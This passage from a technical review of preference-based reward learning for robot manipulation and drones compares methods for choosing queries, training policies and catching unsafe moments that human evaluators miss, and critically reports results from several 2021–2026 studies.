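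STAIR finds stages without anyone defining them. A network trained on the robot's own experience learns how easily the current policy gets from one state to another, and the program treats states that are hard to reach from one another as belonging to different stages. To compare two clips, it averages four such distances, from the start and end of one clip to the start and end of the other. It then combines this stage gap with ensemble disagreement, with both scaled to run from 0 to 1:

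score = (2 − stage gap) × (0.1 + disagreement)

A pair with a stage gap of 0.1 and disagreement of 0.5 scores 1.14. A pair with a higher disagreement of 0.8 but a stage gap of 0.9 scores only 0.99, so the program chooses the first pair.

The researchers compared STAIR with PEBBLE, an established algorithm that they ran with selection by disagreement. The table shows each method's average success at opening a simulated door over five training runs with error-free synthetic labels.

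| Labels | STAIR | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 93% |

STAIR's advantage is largest when labels are scarce. It persisted with imperfect labels, though they could greatly reduce STAIR's success rate. At sweeping a block into a hole, STAIR succeeded 91% of the time with perfect labels. When 10% of the labels were wrong, it succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 30% for PEBBLE.

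Luan and colleagues also argue that people find pairs from the same stage easier to judge. The benchmark can't test this, because a program does the judging and no pair is harder for it than another. In a separate check, the researchers looked at 50 pairs per task without knowing which algorithm had chosen them, and judged that STAIR's pairs came from the same stage more often than PEBBLE's. They didn't measure whether people judge these pairs more accurately.

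Leaving out every pair from different stages would also be risky. In the simple model, the robot moves to the next stage no matter what it does, but a real arm can hold the window handle forever without pulling. A preference for pulling over holding shows that the robot should move on. STAIR's formula only lowers the score of such pairs, so some can still be chosen.

### Telling the evaluator what to look at

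A well-chosen pair can still fail if the evaluator looks at the wrong thing. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with demonstrations, in which people often attend to some features and neglect others. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from a person. A standard program would treat that neglect as evidence of what the demonstrator wants and use its first questions to correct the mistake.

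One program sorts features into three groups and uses the groups to set a prior on the feature weights. It keeps the information from the demonstrations about features the person handled consistently, discards it for neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, have weights near zero. A language model helps identify the irrelevant features. Choosing pairs by information gain then tends to favor those that differ in the neglected features. Before the comparisons, the evaluator can receive a message with the names of those features and a request to focus on them.

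Merker and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, carrying a utensil near a stove and carrying coffee near a laptop. A program provided ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then answered the questions. Compared with standard information gain, corrected starting beliefs improved the learned reward's performance by 13.0% after five answers and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four answers in one version of the utensil task.

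Directing attention helped less consistently in the simulations. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, performance rose and then fell as the program collected more answers about it. The answers showed what the person wanted for that feature, but not how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the evaluator's focus as the program's uncertainty falls.

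In a user study, 12 people also tried standard and corrected beliefs, each with and without the message. In each condition, they answered ten questions for each of two versions of the coffee task. Corrected beliefs and the message each improved the learned reward significantly, and using both improved it more. The message also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, but participants didn't clearly prefer having it. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without help.

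These results show how well the method can work when the program is given the exact features that the demonstrations neglected. The researchers supplied that information in the human study. They also told participants what the robot should do and showed them three good trajectories, so participants were judging by goals they had been given instead of their own.

### Does selection beat random pairs?

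Christiano and colleagues compared policies trained on pairs chosen by disagreement among reward predictors with policies trained on random pairs. They used 700 synthetic labels on the robot tasks and 5,500 on Atari games. On some tasks, selecting pairs by disagreement made performance worse. They describe the disagreement rule as a crude approximation and say that it would be better to choose pairs by the expected value of the information gained from the answer.

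They don't explain why choosing pairs by disagreement hurt. One possible reason is that their program scored every pair separately, so a round could contain many versions of the same question. This is plausible because taking the ten highest-scoring pairs worked poorly in the later batch experiments. The reward models may also disagree most about strange clips that the policy soon stops producing. Or the ensemble may be too uniform for its disagreement to be useful. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, suspect this was why ensemble methods brought no clear benefit over their own selection rule.

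Later tests are more favorable to selecting questions. In the batch experiments, varied and informative questions clearly beat random ones over the first four minutes of learning, including the time spent computing questions. However, choosing questions one at a time performed poorly on two of the five tasks, because the program's search for good trajectories failed. Merker and colleagues also found that choosing questions with their corrected beliefs led to faster learning than asking random ones.

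These comparisons with random pairs used simulated answers. Hirota and colleagues ran the closest test with people. Ten participants watched a physical robot arm pick up a spoon and, instead of comparing pairs, commented on one trajectory at a time, for example by telling the arm to move faster. Choosing trajectories by information gain improved participants' ratings by 8.31% on average compared with choosing them at random.

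Choosing pairs selectively therefore seems worthwhile when a reward has a few known features and people can answer only a few dozen questions. The case is weaker for neural-network rewards that learn from thousands of answers. STAIR does well with these rewards, but it is compared mainly with other selection methods, so its gain over random pairs is unclear. A project using such a network should also test random pairs, which take no extra computation to choose.

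### Rare dangerous behavior

None of these rules is designed to find dangerous behavior, and most don't account for how serious a mistake would be. Suppose a program assigns 99% probability to weights under which a person objects to the arm bumping into someone, and 1% to weights under which a bump is fine. In one pair, only one clip contains a bump. The person would choose that clip with probability 0.1 under the likely weights and 0.9 under the unlikely ones, so the information gain is 0.025 bits. The program would ask the earlier question about a slightly jerky cup first, because its gain is 0.13 bits, even though a wrong belief about bumps could lead to an injury.

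Maximum regret is an exception because it accounts for the size of the loss. In this example, the two probabilities multiply to 0.0099, so the bump would outrank the jerky cup, which scores 1.1, only if the two losses added up to more than about 114 points. The rule can ask about an unlikely but severe mistake, but only if the designer included a feature that registers the bump and the program considered weights that would allow the bump. Many programs also limit the overall size of the weights, which limits how large the loss can appear.

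A selection rule can choose only from the candidate clips. Christiano and colleagues drew theirs from the current policy's recent behavior, where a rare hazard might not appear. Even if it did, their rule could miss it, because the rule looks for disagreement among three reward models, and all three could make the same mistake about a kind of event that none had seen in training. Asking only about plausible trajectories could also exclude useful examples, such as the repeated crashes in Katz and colleagues' driving question.

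Choosing pairs is harder with physical robots. Merker and colleagues showed their clips in simulation because running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm is unsafe without a filter, and with a filter people see only acceptable behavior. They cite a 2026 paper that found that reward models trained on only acceptable behavior give too much reward to behavior that people reject. Until selection rules are designed to find hazards directly, designers can create dangerous clips in simulation and reserve some questions for them, even when those clips score poorly on information gain.

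## Training the policy

Researchers can train a policy from preference comparisons in several ways. They can fit a reward model and have the robot practice, using the model's output as its reward, while people keep comparing trajectories. They can train on a fixed set of recorded trajectories, with no new practice. They can also skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons. The choice depends mainly on how easily the robot can practice and how many comparisons people can make.

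### Practicing against a changing reward

With a reward model in place, the policy's goal is the usual one in reinforcement learning:

goal = average over rollouts of the sum of γᵗ × r(o_t, a_t)

Here r is the reward model's output for the observation and action at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. r changes whenever people answer more queries. Algorithms that learn only from recent rollouts cope better with a changing reward, so Christiano and colleagues chose those. For the robot tasks they also adjusted how strongly the algorithm encouraged random actions, because a policy whose actions have become less random under an old reward may explore too little to find behavior that scores well under the new one.

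PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel published in 2021, reuses old rollouts because discarding them wastes experience. Algorithms that reuse experience store each step with its reward, but stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes. An early reward model might give 0.5 to a moment when the gripper hovers beside the soda can, while a later one gives it 0.1. If the old number stays in memory, the policy keeps learning that hovering is good. PEBBLE recalculates every stored reward each time the reward model changes, so old experience reflects people's latest answers.

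PEBBLE also delays the first query. An untrained arm mostly twitches, and comparing two clips of twitching says little about picking up cans. So the robot first practices without any human input, collecting a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

exploration reward = ln(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbor among visited states)

The robot earns more reward for reaching states far from any it has visited before, so the arm learns to move widely. The first clips people see then show a range of behavior.

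This approach suits simulators, where the robot can easily practice many times. It can still need many preference labels. In the STAIR tests, PEBBLE needed thousands of synthetic labels to learn to open a simulated door reliably.

### Why feedback has to continue

When Christiano and colleagues asked all the queries at the start of training, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. Early in training, the policy constantly misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so clips from this stage contain plenty of information about losing and little about winning. The reward model therefore learned only the defensive part of the task, which the policy then became very good at.

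Continued feedback gives people a chance to correct the reward model but doesn't guarantee that they will, as Tien and colleagues found after 50 rounds of new comparisons. The labels in that experiment were synthetic, so human mistakes can't explain the failure.

### A drone that learned from 1,000 comparisons

Merk and colleagues used preference comparisons to train a policy to fly a drone through powerloops. The policy takes in the drone's position, speed, orientation, rotation and previous command, and outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates. They trained it in simulation for 30 million steps, starting with unsupervised exploration as in PEBBLE, and retrained the reward model every 400,000 steps.

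Their method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), uses five reward networks. At each moment it records the average of their outputs and the spread between them. For a whole clip, the averages add up to a total μ, and the squared spreads add up to σ². REC then replaces the Bradley–Terry rule with:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. Suppose clip A has an average total of 3 and the other clip has an average total of 2. If each total has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the networks, the predicted chance of preferring A is 92%. If the networks disagree more and each standard deviation is 2, the chance falls to 64%.

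REC adds three more steps:

- **Keeping the networks apart.** A penalty holds the average spread near 0.05. Otherwise the networks could come to agree on everything, and the spread would carry no information. The overall size of the uncertainty is therefore partly a setting that the designers chose.
- **Paying for uncertainty.** The policy receives the average reward plus a random bonus that tends to be larger where the networks disagree. This sends the drone toward maneuvers about which more answers would help.
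- **Restarting the worst network.** Before each retraining, the program tests the networks on the newest answers and resets the one that did worst.

The table shows the best score each version reached under the hand-written reward, averaged over three training runs with 1,000 synthetic labels each. Every version uses PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Version | Score | Share of the hand-written reward's score |
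|---|---|---|
| PPO with the hand-written reward | 432 ± 191 | 100% |
| Standard preference method | 239 ± 158 | 55.2% |
| With the new preference rule | 281 ± 187 | 65.0% |
| With the rule and the bonus | 154 ± 174 | 35.6% |
| Full REC | 382 ± 81 | 88.4% |

Merk and colleagues credit the new rule and the bonus with the largest gains. This is consistent with a second test on a simulated walking robot, but not with the drone results, where the bonus lowered the score until the researchers added the restarts. Each version had only three runs, and the results varied so widely that even the gap between 55.2% and 88.4% could be due to chance. The REC runs varied less, which is encouraging because a common failure was that the drone never got past an initial half-flip.

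A separate run used one person's answers to 1,000 comparisons. Labeling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. This run has no comparable score, because the hand-written reward agreed with the person on only 60.7% of decided pairs. The person also chose which version of the policy to fly.

The researchers then loaded the policies onto a real 220-gram quadrotor, with no further training. The quadrotor could produce thrust of 6.5 times its weight and received commands 50 times a second. All four kinds of policy flew continuous powerloops: those trained on the hand-written reward, on synthetic labels with the standard method, on synthetic labels with REC, and on human labels with REC. The flights show that learned acrobatics can transfer to hardware, but they don't show that REC was necessary. The team also used human preferences alone to train a vertical figure-eight, for which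 nobody had written a reward. They kept the same settings, and the drone flew that maneuver too.

### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

A drone can crash in simulation thousands of times for free. A physical arm can't, and a team may already have hundreds of recordings of it. Methods for fixed datasets learn from comparisons of those recordings and never try anything new during training. Since no new clip can expose an error in the reward model, they usually keep the policy close to recorded behavior. A common approach is weighted imitation, in which the policy copies every recorded action, but copies the better ones more strongly:

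goal = sum over recorded steps of exp(A(s, a) / λ) × ln π(a | s)

π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. A(s, a) is the action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it is than the policy's usual behavior in that state. When the comparison is with perfect behavior, this is regret with its sign reversed. The setting λ controls how strongly the policy favors high-advantage actions.

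*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weights in this procedure depend on the advantage of single steps, which comparisons of whole segments leave largely undetermined.

The two earlier reward models for the soda can both give clip A a total of 3, but one gives 2 to closing the gripper and 0 to lifting the can, while the other does the opposite. If these rewards are treated as advantages and λ is 1, single-step weights make the policy copy closing about seven times as strongly as lifting under the first model, and the reverse under the second.

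PAWS gives every action in a segment the same weight, based on the segment's total:

goal = sum over segments, and over the steps in each, of exp(A(segment) / λ) × ln π(a | s)

Under either model, every action in clip A now gets a weight of exp(3), or about 20. Every action in clip B, whose total is 2, gets a weight of exp(2), or about 7, so the ambiguity within a clip no longer affects the policy.

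If λ is too small, a handful of segments dominate training. PAWS chooses λ using the *effective sample size*, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Four equal weights give 4, while weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.6. The designer picks a target, such as 10% of the dataset, and the program finds the matching λ. A 10% target worked best with 500 comparisons, but with 50 the policy did better with a larger target, because 10% left it too little to copy.

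The table gives average success over ten simulated manipulation tasks. A trained expert policy supplied the labels. The Preference Transformer, the strongest competing method on average, uses a sequence of steps to assign rewards.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS's advantage model with single-step weights | 44% | 63% |
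| PAWS | 51.6% | 78.2% |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most informative because only the weighting differs. In another test, Taranovic and colleagues trained the advantage model on 64-step segments, then split them into shorter pieces for the policy update. The success rate fell from 78.2% with 64 steps to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8. With only 50 comparisons, though, PAWS barely beat the Preference Transformer, and on some tasks, such as inserting a peg, it did worse than plain imitation.

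Ten people also labeled 50 pairs each for two of the tasks, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each person's answers. The better of two PAWS versions pressed a button 57.2% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the Preference Transformer, and opened a door 86.0% of the time, compared with 76.9%. Only the door result shows a clear advantage for PAWS.

The recordings suited PAWS because they came from four policies of different skill. A good segment tended to be good throughout, so weighting whole segments mostly meant copying the more skilled policies. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to work better when segments mix good and bad actions. This is a serious limitation for safety, because if an arm carries a cup well for nine-tenths of a segment and bumps someone in the remaining tenth, PAWS copies the bump as strongly as the rest.

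### Doing without a reward model

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It relies on a result from a form of reinforcement learning that values some randomness in behavior. There, an action's advantage under the best policy equals the logarithm of the probability of choosing it, multiplied by a constant α. The policy can therefore take the place of the advantage model. Leaving out the discount on later steps:

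P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (L_A − L_B)))

L_A is the sum of ln π(a | s) over the recorded steps of clip A, and L_B is the same sum for clip B. The predicted chance of preferring A is the logistic function of α(L_A − L_B). If L_A is −4, L_B is −6 and α is 0.5, that chance is 73%. Fitting this rule to the answers makes the actions in preferred clips more likely relative to those in rejected ones. This is about as simple as fitting a reward model, and it requires no separate reinforcement learning.

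CPL suits large fixed datasets. In tests by Taranovic and colleagues, it succeeded 67.6% of the time with 500 synthetic comparisons, well above plain imitation, but only 42.9% of the time with 50, which was below plain imitation.

Moletta and colleagues tested four related methods on physical robots folding cloth. Each starts from a policy that already folds the garment, but in a way other than the preferred one, and keeps a frozen copy of that policy for reference. Training rewards the new policy for reproducing the preferred folds more accurately than the frozen copy does, and the unwanted folds less accurately. The simplest method is direct preference optimization (DPO), first developed for language models. The team's own method, RKO, needs no matched pairs and concentrates on preferred and unwanted recordings that look alike.

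The researchers ran ten attempts for each of nine combinations of garment and folding style, and scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by its correct picks and places. Averaged over the nine combinations, plain imitation scored 0.56. DPO, the simplest form of preference training, did no better at 0.55, but another form, RKO, scored 0.69. The 60 human demonstrations of a preferred fold lasted 24 to 29 seconds each, at most 29 minutes in total, and the unwanted folds can come from existing data.

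CPL and these folding methods learn from recordings. *SP3O* (2026) also drops the reward model, but keeps the robot practicing. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy produces rollouts, and the program cuts them into segments of L steps.
2. Several evaluators judge each pair. If a share p of them prefer clip A, the program estimates the difference in value as D = ln(p / (1 − p)). With 40 votes out of 50, D is ln 4, or about 1.39.
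3. The program estimates how much a changed policy would improve on the previous one:

   improvement ≈ average over pairs of D × ratio_A × ratio_B

Ratio_A is the probability of clip A's actions under the changed policy divided by their probability under the policy that produced them. Ratio_B is the same ratio for clip B, with the probability under the previous policy as the divisor. The program adjusts the policy to raise the estimate based on these ratios, and limits how much each ratio can affect it. After several adjustments, the new policy produces the next rollouts.

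The clips don't have to start in the same state, and actions can have random outcomes, which restricts several other methods without reward models.

*SP3O* also derives a trade-off in segment length. Suppose evaluators can watch N steps per round. With probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating the policy's value is at most:

√(L × ln(2/δ) / N) / (1 − γ) + γ^(L−1) × ν

Longer segments increase the first term because the same amount of footage yields fewer of them. They reduce the second term because the evaluator sees more of what happens and relies less on guessing what follows. In that term, ν is the largest error an evaluator can make in judging how well things will go from the last step onward. With γ at 0.99, going from 5 steps to 50 roughly triples the first term and cuts the second from 0.96ν to 0.61ν. As the formula predicts, the best segments for Half-Cheetah, a simulated running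 robot, were longer when the researchers allowed more footage per round.

In the robot tests, a program answered every query. At the longest time limits, *SP3O* beat three other methods without reward models on all three simulated robots, with at least one of the three segment lengths tried. The tests included no method with a reward model, the comparison a robotics team would most need. They also used far more answers than people could give. With 1,000-step rollouts and 50-step segments, the set-up implies 90,000 pairs over the full training, or 4.5 million answers at 50 votes per pair. Christiano's team needed about 700 for a simulated robot, because a reward model can apply what it learned from each answer to new behavior. *SP3O* acknowledges the problem and suggests automated feedback, so for now the method mainly suits tasks where a program can judge the behavior.

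### Several named qualities on a physical arm

Apart from automatically labeled visual reward models, robotics groups in 2026 have tried to get more out of each minute of human attention. Torne and colleagues do so with their separate comparisons for each named quality. The policy learns to reproduce recorded actions, given the reward model's score for each quality:

goal = sum over recorded steps of ln π(a | s, score for quality 1, score for quality 2, …)

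During training, the policy might receive a toast recording with scores of 0.5 for speed and −2.1 for hygiene. A bad recording still teaches the policy what unhygienic plating looks like. When the robot works on its own, the operator sets the input scores high. The team repeats the cycle as the policy improves, collecting new rollouts and answers.

The policy was a large pretrained model controlling a Franka arm. The table shows success over 20 attempts per task. People provided all the labels. The overall-preference method used roughly as many labels as the new method, except on the shorts task, where matching the number would have cost too much.

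| Task | Pairs compared by quality | Imitating successful runs | One overall preference | Named qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 325 | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Plate toast | 295 | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 239 | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 250 | 29% | 19% | 81% |

The bowl task exaggerates the new method's advantage, because there were three bowls and only that method let the operator request a particular one. Without that task, the method still leads imitation of successful runs by 33 percentage points. People chose their own qualities only for the toast task, and the researchers fixed the list for the others. Much of the gain may therefore come from asking separate questions rather than from letting people invent them.

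Asking about several qualities also saves time, since people can give several answers after one viewing. Torne and colleagues found this about 1.85 times faster per label than asking for one overall preference, though they don't report the total hours people spent.

The policy's success depends heavily on how it uses the scores. In a simulated task of sorting two objects in order, the full method succeeded 84% of the time. When the researchers averaged the scores into one number and used it for weighted imitation, success fell to 18%. Keeping the qualities separate also let the policy combine them. In another simulation, the fast recordings all placed a nut on the left peg, and the recordings that used the right peg were all slow. The policy learned to place the nut on the right peg quickly.

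### Corrections as preferences

When someone takes over from a robot that is about to fail, the takeover implies that the person's action was better than what the robot was going to do. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi et al., 2026) turns these takeovers into training data. It cuts each one into windows of ten actions, or a third of a second, and uses the robot's policy to generate the actions the robot would have taken from the same starting point. It then trains a preference model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry rule, always treating the person's actions as better.

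The policy itself stays frozen. It produces actions by starting from random noise and refining it in small steps, and at each step the program adds a push toward actions that the preference model scores higher:

new action = old action + step size × (policy's direction + w × slope of the preference score)

The setting w controls the strength of the push. Two penalties during training limit how steep the slope gets and keep it near zero around expert demonstrations, where the robot needs no correction. With w unchanged, success fell to 15% when one penalty was removed and to 5% when the other was.

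The team tested a Franka arm on plugging in Ethernet, USB, SATA and charger connectors, with 50 attempts at each.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Frozen policy alone | 69.0% |
| Guidance from recorded successes and failures | 76.0% |
| Imitating the corrections | 84.5% |
| *PreferenceFlow* | 90.5% |

For each task, people corrected the robot in 50 runs, taking over for about two to five seconds per run. This took roughly two to four minutes of human control, plus the time spent watching and the 50 demonstrations that trained the original policy. Ten corrected runs were enough to raise success to 78.5%. The improvement over the frozen policy is solid, but the lead over simply imitating the corrections is 12 successes in 200 attempts, which could be chance. An even simpler method, in which the frozen policy proposes five action sequences and the robot runs the one the preference model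 scores highest, did as well, with 92% success.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, use corrections while the robot is still learning by trial and error. The robot also receives a reward of 1 when an image classifier detects success. At states where someone intervened, training adds a second loss:

preference loss = β(s) × (distance from the person's action − distance from the rejected action)

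Lowering this loss moves the policy toward what the person did and away from what the robot had proposed. The factor β(s), a learned number between 0 and 1, grows where the person's action still has higher expected success than the policy's own, and shrinks toward 0 where nobody intervened.

On a physical Franka arm working without human help, the policy trained with OHP-RL pressed a bell in 100% of attempts, pushed a ball to its goal in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%. SILRI, the strongest of the five methods compared with it, combines reinforcement learning with imitation of operators' corrections and reached 100%, 46% and 66%. Only the ball task showed a large difference in final success. Corrections that move the arm out of danger but not toward the goal are poor examples to imitate, but they still show which action the operator rejected. When operators gave only this kind of correction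 on the sandbag task, success fell to 52% with OHP-RL and 30% with SILRI.

Even with preferences, the policy needed reinforcement learning on the success reward. Without it, the success rate at pressing a bell fell from 100% to 34%. The preferences mainly changed how the robot did the task. A policy trained without them tended to rush in and move sideways near the bell, which could tip it over, while one trained with the full method came down from above. Mo and colleagues report that people intervened less as training went on, but not how many hours those people spent.

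Both methods ignore what the robot did before the person stepped in. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also uses this earlier behavior, drawing on 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm moving objects. Wang assumes that the robot's behavior got steadily worse as the takeover approached, so one set of comparisons ranks each moment above the next. Another set compares moments on the corrected path with matching moments on the path the robot had planned. The comparisons from before the takeover were best for predicting when a person would step in, with an average error of around a second. The matched moments were better for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, and worked far better than a single comparison between the two whole paths. This fits the diagnosis in PAWS, since a model that has to score single moments learns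 more from comparisons of single moments. Wang didn't train a policy, so the study doesn't show whether these extra comparisons would improve a robot's behavior.

Corrections focus human effort on the robot's visible mistakes, so they suit a capable policy with a few recurring faults. But they depend on someone noticing the fault in time. If the arm passes too close to a person's hand and the operator doesn't react, that moment produces no preference, and *OHP-RL* trains its β toward zero there.

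## Whether evaluators notice unsafe moments

Comparisons and corrections can teach a robot to avoid a danger only if somebody noticed it. Suppose an arm carries a can across a table, knocks another can on the way and then sets its own can down neatly. The knock is an unsafe *intermediate state*, one that the robot passes through before the end of the task. An evaluator can miss such a state because it happened outside the clip or because they overlooked it on screen. Some unsafe states aren't visible at all, such as when an arm presses too hard on the table.

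The end of a run often doesn't show whether the robot did something unsafe along the way. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 97 simulated tasks that a robot can complete either safely or unsafely. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate, but the can is holding up a bottle. If the robot goes straight for the can, the bottle falls, but the run still passes if the only test is whether the can reached the plate. Four pretrained policies completed 34% of their attempts, and 71% of those successes were unsafe. Ordinary tasks contain fewer hazards of this kind, so their rate of unsafe successes is probably much lower.

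### Moments outside the clip

If a 10-second run contains one 0.2-second contact, a random 1.5-second clip from the run has a 20% chance of including at least part of the contact and about a 15% chance of including all of it. The clip can start anywhere in the first 8.5 seconds, and it includes part of the contact if the clip starts during the contact or in the 1.5 seconds before, a span of 1.7 seconds (1.7 / 8.5 = 20%). Both chances are lower if the contact comes near the beginning or end of the run.

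Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips and about 700 comparisons for their robot tasks, which makes 1,400 clips. If one run in 50 includes such a contact, and people notice half of the contacts they are shown, then:

noticed contacts = 1,400 × 1/50 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 2.8

The table repeats the calculation for more common and rarer contacts.

| Runs with a contact | Clips that show it | Contacts noticed | Chance that nobody notices any |
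|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 28 | 14 | close to 0% |
| 1 in 50 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 6% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 76% |

The contact rates and the 50% are assumptions, but the result doesn't depend on their exact values. Even if people noticed every contact on screen, the middle row would rise only to between five and six. Those few answers would also be outnumbered by almost 700 others. An evaluator who notices a contact may still prefer that clip because the other one is worse in a different way.

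The schedule of queries can make habits that develop late in training harder to catch. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their comparisons on clips from an untrained policy, then gradually asked for comparisons less often. The rate fell to half its initial value after 2 million steps of training and would be a tenth after 18 million. An untrained arm flails, so early clips may contain many collisions. But if a skilled policy later learns to save time by brushing past a cup, people see relatively few clips of that behavior.

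A clip may start after an unsafe moment and show only its consequences. Contractors who judged Atari games for Christiano and colleagues learned to treat a clip that began after the player's death as average play, and to mark it down only if the clip might show the death. Under the same rule, evaluators wouldn't penalize a robot for knocking over a can if the clip began with the can already on its side. A clip can also end before an unsafe outcome is visible. Luo and colleagues keep their simulation running for five seconds after the robot reaches its goal, because an object may slide, roll away or fall after the robot lets go.

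Complete runs show every contact, but the evaluator has to spot a fifth of a second in a much longer video.

### Moments people overlook

*FARPLS* began with a study of how people compare robot videos. Twelve people, most of them unfamiliar with robotics, each compared 36 pairs of recordings in which a simulated arm picked up one of six cans and placed it in a bin. Afterward they watched a recording of their own screen and explained what they were thinking during the comparisons. One participant had not noticed a minor collision between the can and the table.

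That is a single case, so it doesn't establish an error rate. It is still informative because indifference to safety is an unlikely explanation, given that everyone in the study named either safety or efficiency as their top priority. Other participants had trouble deciding what a collision meant. One thought the robot must not knock a can over, because it probably couldn't pick the can up again. He then saw the robot push a can down and grab it, and changed how much weight he gave to collisions. Several people also grew bored or tired, and one called the work "incredibly tedious".

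The researchers then designed an interface to help with these problems. It places buttons under the two videos, including one for each collision, and clicking a button replays the corresponding moment in a loop. Hovering over a button shows a still image from the camera angle that captures the event best. Charts show how unusual a run is, for instance in its length or smoothness. The program begins with pairs that differ clearly, and after each repeated pair it either praises the person's consistency or suggests a break.

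In the 42-person trial that measured consistency, 21 people used this interface and 21 used plain side-by-side videos. Each person compared 105 different pairs.

| | Plain videos | Full interface |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labeling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Mental effort, out of 7 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| "I may overlook important details", out of 7 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
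| Support for finding important features, out of 7 | 4.1 | 5.8 |

The differences in consistency, time and support were statistically significant, but those in mental effort and worry about overlooked details were not. People felt better supported but no surer that they had caught everything, which is understandable because people can't easily judge how much they have missed.

The trial didn't measure how many collisions people noticed. Consistency is a poor substitute, because people can miss the same collision twice. After the trial, all 21 people in the plain-video group said they had taken collisions into account, but this shows only that they cared about collisions in general. The trial also didn't separate the effect of the replay buttons from the effects of the charts, the order of the pairs or the messages, and a reminder to stay attentive could account for some of the gain in consistency.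 There was too little data to train a reward model, so nobody knows whether the extra nine minutes would have produced a safer robot. Every recording showed a successful run of at most about eight seconds, so people never had to weigh a collision against a failure.

### People checked against a simulator

A simulator records every contact, so researchers can check human judgments against that record. Luo and colleagues had reviewers watch 240 recorded runs and label each one safe or unsafe without seeing the results of the automatic checks. Going by the published percentages, the checks flagged 167 runs, and the reviewers flagged 160 of those, or 96%. For hazards that arise while the robot is moving, such as knocking over a stack of cans, the reviewers flagged 54 out of 57.

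These conditions were close to the best case for noticing unsafe moments. The reviewers had each task's safety requirement in front of them and judged one run at a time, and more than two-thirds of the runs were unsafe. Many of the hazards also left visible traces, such as a toppled object. Luo and colleagues warn that brief contacts, small clearance violations and subtle position changes may be hard to see on video, so they treat the human labels as a consistency check rather than as the truth. Their automatic checks also leave out the briefest touches, because they count a contact only if it exceeds 0.1 newtons and lasts several frames.

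A harder test produced much worse results. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) simulated a four-legged robot sharing a home with a person. An expert looked at sets of three still frames and decided whether the robot was moving safely, touching its surroundings or touching the person. Vision-language models answered the same question. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of real contacts that a model found with the share of its contact reports that were correct.

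| Judge | Touching surroundings, onboard views | Touching surroundings, all views | Touching person, onboard views | Touching person, all views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 34.2 | 60.2 | 77.6 | 88.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.7 | 43.1 | 61.5 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 68.2 |

The onboard views came from cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, and the full set added two outside cameras. With only the onboard views, the expert did no better than the models at detecting contact with walls and furniture. Wang and colleagues explain that no onboard camera showed the robot's whole body and that light contact left no visible trace. The outside cameras helped a great deal, although the expert always did that part of the test second and may have improved with practice. The expert also raised fewer false alarms with all views, wrongly predicting a collision in 22%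 of near misses, compared with 47% with the onboard views.

These results come from one viewer looking at still frames, and some of the clips counted as contact with the surroundings also showed contact with the person being filmed. They don't give a detection rate for ordinary evaluators watching video. For preference learning, the most important number is how often people notice a contact that the simulator recorded when they are comparing two clips without being told what to look for. None of these studies measured it, so the 50% in the earlier calculation could be far too high or too low.

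### Forces nobody can see

Evaluators can't notice a danger that isn't visible in the video, however carefully they watch. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty on large motor torques from their robot tasks.

That was reasonable for a test of whether a robot can learn from human comparisons, but on a physical robot, large torques can wear out the motors or injure someone. Suppose two arms wipe a table along the same path, and one presses five times as hard. An evaluator would call the clips a tie, so the reward model would learn to score them equally. It could even learn to favor high torque if evaluators like fast movement and fast movement takes more torque. The reward model also receives the robot's actions, so it could learn to penalize high torque if evaluators' answers favored clips with lower torque.

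People seem to care about such quantities when somebody points them out. In the *FARPLS* trial, 14 of the 21 people who watched plain videos said they had not considered contact force, and 18 said they had not considered power use. Participants in the earlier interviews said they would consider both if they had the information. One person who used the full interface compared power use when two runs looked equally good on collisions and smoothness.

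An engineer can put the missing measurement on the screen, or leave the evaluator out of it and write the rule by hand:

total reward = learned reward − w × (torque)²

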